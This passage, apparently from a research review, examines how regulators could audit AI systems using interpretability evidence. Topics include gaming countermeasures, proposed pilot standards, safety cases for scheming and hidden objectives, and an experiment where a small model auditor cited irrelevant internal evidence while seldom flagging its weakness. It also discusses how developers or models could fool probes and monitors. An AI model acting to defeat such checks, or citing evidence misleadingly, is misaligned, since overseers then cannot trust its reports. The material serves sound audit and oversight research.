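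The city's enforcement was weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review of it that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The city agency responsible had found one problem in 32 companies' audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test complaints to the city's hotline, and 75 percent never reached the agency.

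The agency accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It declined to investigate all of the potential problems or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which conducts these audits and so has an interest in the subject.

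### What could stop each kind of gaming

Researchers and regulators have tried several countermeasures, though mostly outside audits of AI models' internals.

| Countermeasure | What it should prevent | Where it has been tried |
|---|---|---|
| An analysis plan fixed in advance | Filing the best of many analyses | Mahale's study |
| Tests chosen by the auditor | Easy claims and easy test data | The UK AI Security Institute's cyber test of Mythos 5 |
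| Undisclosed test data | Fitting the model or map to the test | The 2025 contest on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark |
| Null baselines | Scores that a meaningless explanation could reach | Mahale's random circuits and the random words of Hsia and colleagues |
| Penalties | Any of these, if detection is likely | Basel's capital multiplier and New York's fines |

Besides registering a plan, Mahale drafted an abstract for each possible outcome and kept a dated list of departures from the plan. A registered plan would constrain a developer less than it constrains a drug company, which can write its plan before any patient has an outcome to report. A developer could run every analysis in private and then register the one that worked. To prevent this, the developer would have to register the plan before it finished training the model, or the auditor would have to choose the analysis.

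Keeping the test data secret would not have stopped Hsia and colleagues. Their detector worked on reviews it had not been trained on because it detected missing words rather than particular reviews. Null baselines, which test the system on meaningless explanations, are more promising. An auditor could highlight random words, run the developer's system on them and become suspicious if the score was high. But Hsia and colleagues trained a separate detector for each way of choosing words, so a detector trained only on the developer's explanations might not respond to random ones. The auditor should therefore try several kinds of meaningless explanation.

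Penalties work only if developers expect to face them. New York City can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or about $550,000 a year. If the employer sees a 1 percent chance of being fined, the expected cost is about $5,500, which is small compared with the cost of a discrimination lawsuit. Penalties should probably also keep rising steeply with each further failure, since banks in the trading data that had just crossed the first threshold had many more exceptions. If Basel's rule on missing results applied, an employer could not avoid a bad score by publishing nothing.

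Economists could detect the banks' behaviour because borrowers eventually defaulted and trading losses exceeded forecasts. A regulator relying on IIA would have no later outcome to check it against, so an independent measurement may be the best substitute. Behn and colleagues found that banks underestimated risk less for the few firms that had an outside credit rating, perhaps because the banks knew that supervisors could compare their estimates with the rating. An auditor who reruns the developer's analysis, and then runs a different one, would give the regulator a similar comparison.

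## Proposed standards for internal evidence

An auditor who reruns a developer's analysis has to know which analysis to ask for and what result to accept. Researchers have proposed several standards, and the most detailed comes from Seth and Sankarapu. Both work for Lexsi Labs, an interpretability company that could benefit if regulators began to ask for this kind of evidence.

### The audit gap

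Seth and Sankarapu define the audit gap as how far the model access that outside evaluators can routinely get falls short of the access needed for the evidence a law accepts. They use four levels of access from Casper and colleagues, ranked from outputs only to the full weights, and add a fifth for a state that can use its legal powers. They rate a law green if it has no gap, amber if special access arrangements could close the gap, and red if closing it would take access that evaluators do not have at scale.

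They applied this scheme to 21 instruments. Seventeen are laws, guidelines and similar documents from 13 jurisdictions. The other four, which include California's vetoed SB 1047 and the developers' own safety frameworks, are for comparison. Three instruments were rated red: the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, SB 53 and SB 1047. Sixteen were amber, and one, a UN resolution, has no rating. Only Singapore's AI Verify was partly green, because it is mostly limited to properties that output tests can measure, such as robustness to specified inputs.

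The inventory is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 instruments against the legal text and used secondary sources for the rest. They overlooked the fines in SB 53, even though it was one of the four. Their coding also departs from their definition. They record that the evidence SB 53 accepts requires access only to outputs and documents, which outside evaluators often have already, so by that definition there should be no gap. They still mark it red because nobody could verify claims about catastrophic risk with that evidence. That worry is reasonable, but it concerns a gap between the claim and the evidence, which more access would not necessarily close.

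### A pilot with three classes of evidence

Seth and Sankarapu do not want to make internal evidence compulsory yet, because they think the methods are too immature. They propose a voluntary pilot instead. In their example, a developer claims that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. Besides ordinary refusal rates, the developer would supply three classes of internal evidence:

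- a linear probe that predicts from the activations whether a request is one the model should refuse
- an activation patching result that identifies components whose removal makes the model refuse less often
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training, to show that the probe's direction or the circuit emerged during that training

The pilot has six conditions.

| Condition | What it requires |
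|---|---|
| P1 | A claim of the form "the model reliably does X in context C", which the verifier can settle with its own held-out data |
| P2 | All three classes of internal evidence, plus ordinary refusal rates |
| P3 | Minimum scores that the verifier or another independent body sets in advance: a probe AUROC of 0.95, an ablation effect of 1.5 standard deviations, and any positive difference between the model before and after training |
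| P4 | A repeat of each analysis by the verifier, on secure hardware that keeps the weights and training data sealed |
| P5 | A limit on computing, agreed beforehand, such as one day on one high-end chip |
| P6 | A published report, even if the verifier cannot reproduce the results |

P3 prevents a developer from negotiating an easy pass mark, since the two sides may agree on stricter scores but not looser ones. P5 stops the verifier from searching indefinitely for a failure.

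However, the minimum scores are lenient. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 catches only half of the dangerous requests at a 1 percent false-positive rate, if its readings for dangerous and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width. The ablation minimum depends on how much the refusal rate varies before ablation. If the rate averages 99 percent across batches of requests, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, a component qualifies when removing it lowers the rate to 97.5 percent. Any improvement is enough to pass the comparison before and after training.

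Seth and Sankarapu think probes and small-scale patching are practical now on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Full patching of models with more than 405 billion weights is beyond current secure hardware. They also expect developers to be reluctant to share the version of a model from before safety training.

A more basic problem is that P1 admits only claims that a verifier can settle with held-out data. This excludes the claim that a model has no hidden objective, because nobody has such data for an unknown objective. Yet the main argument for internal evidence was that output tests cannot establish that claim. The pilot would therefore test internal methods on claims for which output tests already work fairly well. That is a sensible way to learn whether outsiders can repeat the measurements, but a pass would provide little evidence about whether the methods work on the claims that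 prompted the proposal.

Seth and Sankarapu concede that internal evidence could be as fragile as the evidence it supplements, and that a developer could train a model to produce a convenient probe direction or circuit. They hope that three lines of evidence will be harder to game than one. That depends on whether the three fail for different reasons, which the pilot would have to test on models with known faults.

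### Standards for the research itself

Lan and colleagues, most of whom work for the company Martian, want researchers to develop minimal guidelines together on a public platform, and they deliberately propose no pass marks. Anyone could use the platform to post a failed replication or question a single chart, even long after a paper came out. The platform would also link each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. If one of those assumptions proved false, it would mark the claim as doubtful and alert the people following it. A regulator could use a similar system to identify filings that need another look. For example, after Sutter and colleagues published their work on parasite features, any filing that treated a high score from a linear map as proof of a real variable would have needed one.

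The platform would depend on volunteers, who now gain little from checking other people's results. Lan and colleagues suggest that reviewers could build a public portfolio, but they leave open who would settle disputes over the guidelines and how regulators would enforce them. They also advise against trusting such a system until people have tested it in practice.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, offer something more concrete. Their survey shares three authors with the proposal for a platform, which it nonetheless describes as largely conceptual. They would assess a finding on five dimensions:

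- whether the importance scores a method gives to components match the measured effects of changing them
- how much of the behaviour the finding accounts for
- whether it survives new random seeds, settings and wordings
- whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour
- whether the explanation helps people predict or repair the model

Several dimensions have formulas. Necessity, for example, is the share of a behaviour that disappears when the researcher ablates the components. If a model refuses 90 percent of dangerous requests before the ablation and 45 percent after it, necessity is 1 − 45/90 = 0.50. Barez and colleagues also propose ablating random components of the same total size. If that reduced refusals to 50 percent, the random components would score 0.44, and the 0.50 would be weak evidence that the chosen components matter more than others.

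Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. If an ablation lowers refusals by 45 points and accuracy on ordinary questions by 15, specificity is 45/60 = 0.75. Adding a second control behaviour that falls by 30 points would reduce it to 0.50. A developer could raise the score by choosing controls that the ablation hardly affects, so an auditor should choose the controls.

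The fifth dimension, the most unusual, is how much more accurately people predict the model's behaviour on new inputs when they have the explanation than when they don't. None of the usual scores for circuits or alignment maps measures this. Studies to test it are slow and expensive, and an explanation that helps an interpretability researcher might not help a bank examiner. Barez and colleagues would require researchers to report all five dimensions, including unfavourable results, but admit that any threshold for success may be arbitrary until researchers have calibrated it.

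### Stating the assumptions

*Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) proposes that interpretability researchers adopt a rule from economics. An economist who claims that a training course raised wages must state the assumptions under which the data would show this, such as that the people who took the course were otherwise similar to those who did not. Lin and Liu say an interpretability paper should state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. The main text should list the assumptions in a numbered section and explain how the conclusions would change if those assumptions failed. For each core assumption, the researchers should run a test, measure how sensitive the result is, or state what finding would count against it.

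One assumption behind using interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as evidence is that the search found a real correspondence between the network and the algorithm, but a high IIA score does not establish that it did.

To show that the rule is needed, Lin and Liu audited ten papers, including the 2023 papers that introduced distributed alignment search and applied it to Alpaca. None had a section on assumptions. Six discussed them in part, and four did not state them. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions, three did so with caveats, and two kept the score separate from the causal claim. One person did all the coding, and the papers were not a random sample. Some of the verdicts are also debatable. For example, Lin and Liu found no test in the Alpaca study that could have falsified its claim, although the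 study compared rival algorithms and checked whether its alignment transferred to new price ranges.

In a larger check of 30 papers, two coders found no section on assumptions in any paper. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they read only abstracts and basic details such as titles, which cannot show whether the main text has such a section. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26.

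The rule does not depend on these counts, and a developer could follow it with little effort. An auditor would at least learn which assumptions to challenge. But a stated assumption may still be false, and a developer could avoid the rule by describing its finding without causal words. Lin and Liu also acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate.

### Internal evidence from the wrong case

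Good evidence does not help an audit if the auditor does not check that it is relevant. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested this using the small language model Qwen 2.5 7B as the auditor. For each of 60 passages from AI laws and policies, such as the AI Act's exceptions to the high-risk category, the model wrote ten reports, each with a different package of evidence.

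The internal evidence came from another small model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage. It included labelled sparse autoencoder features and logit lens readings. In one of the ten conditions, Yoo gave the auditor internal evidence from a different passage without saying so. Human reviewers scored 240 of the reports from 1 to 5. Higher scores are better in every column except the last.

| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
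|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts and notes | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

The auditor cited 10.1 pieces of evidence per report when the internal evidence was relevant and 9.7 when it was not. In 39 of the 60 reports with the wrong evidence, reviewers judged the interpretation largely correct but gave the worst score for misuse. The auditor had apparently understood the passage by reading it, then cited irrelevant evidence to support its interpretation. It warned that the evidence was weak in only 3 of those 39 reports. A regulator who checked only whether the conclusions were plausible would have missed the problem.

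The experiment differs from a real model audit because it concerned the meaning of a law, which does not depend on what happens inside Gemma. The internal evidence was therefore never essential, though it might be if the claim concerned Gemma itself. Yoo did not test human auditors, who might be more careful. The misuse scores also exaggerate the contrast, since a report without internal evidence had none to misuse. The combined package did best on usefulness, but it contained about 23 items, compared with 3 in the package of extracts and notes, so the extra material may explain the difference.

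A regulator could easily copy the control by occasionally giving its reviewers internal evidence from a different model and checking whether their conclusion changed. If the conclusion stayed the same, the reviewers were not relying on the internal evidence, even if they cited it.

### Interpretability in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes how the method spread from safety-critical engineering to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, and then to AI. Researchers have suggested including internal evidence in safety cases. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) mentions proposals to use sparse autoencoders in safety cases for advanced AI. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the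 more cautious claim that interpretability would help build safety cases only "if thorough enough".

The format would require a developer to write down steps that a score leaves out. Suppose the developer argues that its coding assistant has no hidden objective because a probe detected none. This argument assumes that the probe detects planted objectives and that it would also detect one that arose in ordinary training. If an auditor is 95 percent confident of the first claim and, given the first, 60 percent confident of the second, the auditor should be only 57 percent confident that both are true. Running the probe on more inputs would not change that figure.

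Outside review can expose weak steps in a safety argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's published argument that a model is unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while deceiving its overseers. The reviewers raised new concerns that materially affected how far the argument applied. An argument from inability doesn't require anyone to establish what the model wants, but it will fail once models become capable enough.

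*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) addresses the concern that an AI can now write a coherent safety case that nobody at the company understands. It proposes that the person who approves a release show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. That person would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. The safety case would have to identify its simplifications and argue that each is true enough for the decision. This requirement would suit circuits, which always leave out part of the network.

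Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They devised tests of understanding but did not give them to anyone, so it is still unclear whether the tests would catch a manager who had merely learned the right phrases.

### Require it, admit it or do without it

*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) takes the strongest position in favour of internal evidence. It calls internal transparency a basic requirement and proposes that developers build models that log which circuits produced each decision, so that auditors, insurers and buyers can inspect the logs. It also acknowledges that current tools do not scale to the largest models and that a compelling explanation may be false. Such a rule would therefore require logs that nobody yet knows how to produce reliably for the largest models.

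A year later, Seth and Sankarapu limited the requirement to claims that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive, and proposed only a voluntary pilot. They also list three developments over the next two or three years that would change their view:

- evaluators routinely catch hidden objectives before release without internal evidence
- pilots show that internal evidence distinguishes sound models from misaligned ones no better than well-designed output tests do
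- oversight bodies routinely accept records of a developer's process as sufficient evidence that catastrophic risks are absent

Seth and Sankarapu think any one of these conditions would suggest that the audit gap is temporary, and any two would suggest that their proposal is misdirected. AuditBench already offers some support for the second condition, since its three best tools used only outputs. Seth and Sankarapu nevertheless cite it in favour of internal evidence. The third condition is an odd test, because a regulator can accept a false claim.

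A middle position is to admit internal evidence only as support for other evidence. Yoo comes close to this by treating internal access as something to validate rather than trust. Lan and colleagues want their guidelines to be one consideration among many. People who hold this view should move towards requiring internal evidence if it finds, at a known error rate, naturally occurring faults that good output tests miss. They should move towards excluding it if it makes auditors perform worse, as it sometimes did in AuditBench and in Yoo's experiment.

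Others would rely on outcomes and on the developer's process. The case for outcomes alone is strongest where harms are common enough to count, as in much of medicine. Seth and Sankarapu report, but do not endorse, the argument for process, which is that many AI laws are deliberately written to call for documented risk management and incident reports because complete verification is impossible. Lan and colleagues object that relying on outcomes still requires someone to define a good outcome and check that the tests resemble real use. They are right, but better outcome tests would meet that objection without internal evidence.

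Those who favour judging a model by its outcomes and development process should reconsider if internal evidence exposed a serious fault that good output tests and a well-documented process had missed, and later events confirmed the fault. Anthropic's work on the Mythos models does not meet this standard because it mostly explained behaviour that other tests had already found.

### A constructed example: the lender and the postcode

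In this invented example, a lender uses a neural network to approve or refuse loans. It removed the postcode from the inputs before training and now claims that the network does not use postcode. As evidence, it reports an IIA of 0.97 for an algorithm with two inner variables: whether the applicant can afford the loan and whether they repaid earlier loans. The algorithm approves the loan if both are true. The lender found the variables with distributed alignment search and tested them on 2,000 new swaps, of which 1,940 gave the predicted decision.

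The auditor first has to establish what the claim means. If it means only that the postcode is not an input, the auditor can check it against the list of inputs, and the IIA is irrelevant. But a regulator presumably wants to know whether the network infers the applicant's neighbourhood from other information, such as their employer and nearest branch, and then penalises applicants from some areas. The algorithm has no variable for neighbourhood, so none of the 2,000 swaps tested this directly.

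Sampling error is a minor concern, since the 95 percent interval runs from 0.962 to 0.977. The null baseline matters more. The lender tested only applicants on whom the network and the algorithm already agreed, and just 400 of the swaps should have changed the decision. A method that changed nothing would therefore score 0.80. All 60 failures were among those 400 swaps, so the network followed the algorithm in 85 percent of the cases where the decision should have changed.

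The auditor then sorts the 400 swaps by where the base applicant lives.

| Area | Decisions that should have changed | Decisions that did change |
|---|---|---|
| A few poor districts | 40 | 4 (10%) |
| Everywhere else | 360 | 336 (93%) |

In the poor districts, the network kept refusing applicants even after a swap gave them the finances of someone it should approve. It seems to refuse almost everyone there. The lender's score did not show this because the test left out every applicant the network and the algorithm disagreed on, including creditworthy people in those districts whom the network had refused. This is a strong reason to doubt the claim, but the districts might have something else in common, such as a large employer that offers only insecure jobs.

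As further baselines, the auditor could fit the same kind of map to an untrained network and to an absurd algorithm, such as one that approves people born in even-numbered months. This would show how easily the method finds spurious features. The auditor could also test a rival algorithm that includes neighbourhood. If the rival scored 0.99 on the same swaps and a version with scrambled neighbourhoods did not, the comparison would count against the lender.

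For a removal test, the auditor trains a probe to read the neighbourhood from the activations, removes the direction the probe finds and reruns 10,000 applications. Suppose 240 decisions change, compared with an average of 30 when the auditor removes a random direction. The network then probably uses neighbourhood or something closely related to it, such as income, so the auditor should check whether the network still responds normally to income after the removal. If only about 30 decisions had changed, the result would have supported the lender's claim without proving it. As Lin and Liu point out, removing something may have no effect because the network stores the same information elsewhere.

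The lender's new swaps also came from the regions it had used to fit the map. In those regions, income and neighbourhood usually go together, so the swaps do little to separate them. The auditor needs data from other regions, especially on applicants for whom the two diverge, such as well-paid people in poor districts.

An outsider should then repeat the analysis, first with the lender's code and then with a different layer, map and sample. Under Mahale's filing rule, the lender could file its statement only if a large enough share of the defensible analyses agreed. The outsider would need access to the weights or to a secure system that could run the tests.

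Some of the most useful checks need no internal access. The auditor can replace the employer and branch in 10,000 applications with ones typical of another area, leave income and repayment history unchanged, and count how many decisions change. The auditor can also track repayment of approved loans. If borrowers from the poor districts default less often than borrowers elsewhere with similar finances, the network may have applied a stricter standard to them. This check could take years, and it would not show whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

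The lender might do better to file a different claim, for example that approval rates for applicants with the same income and repayment history differ by less than two percentage points between areas. An auditor could test that using only the model's outputs. Even Seth and Sankarapu, who doubt output tests more than most, rate them sufficient for claims about limits on bias.
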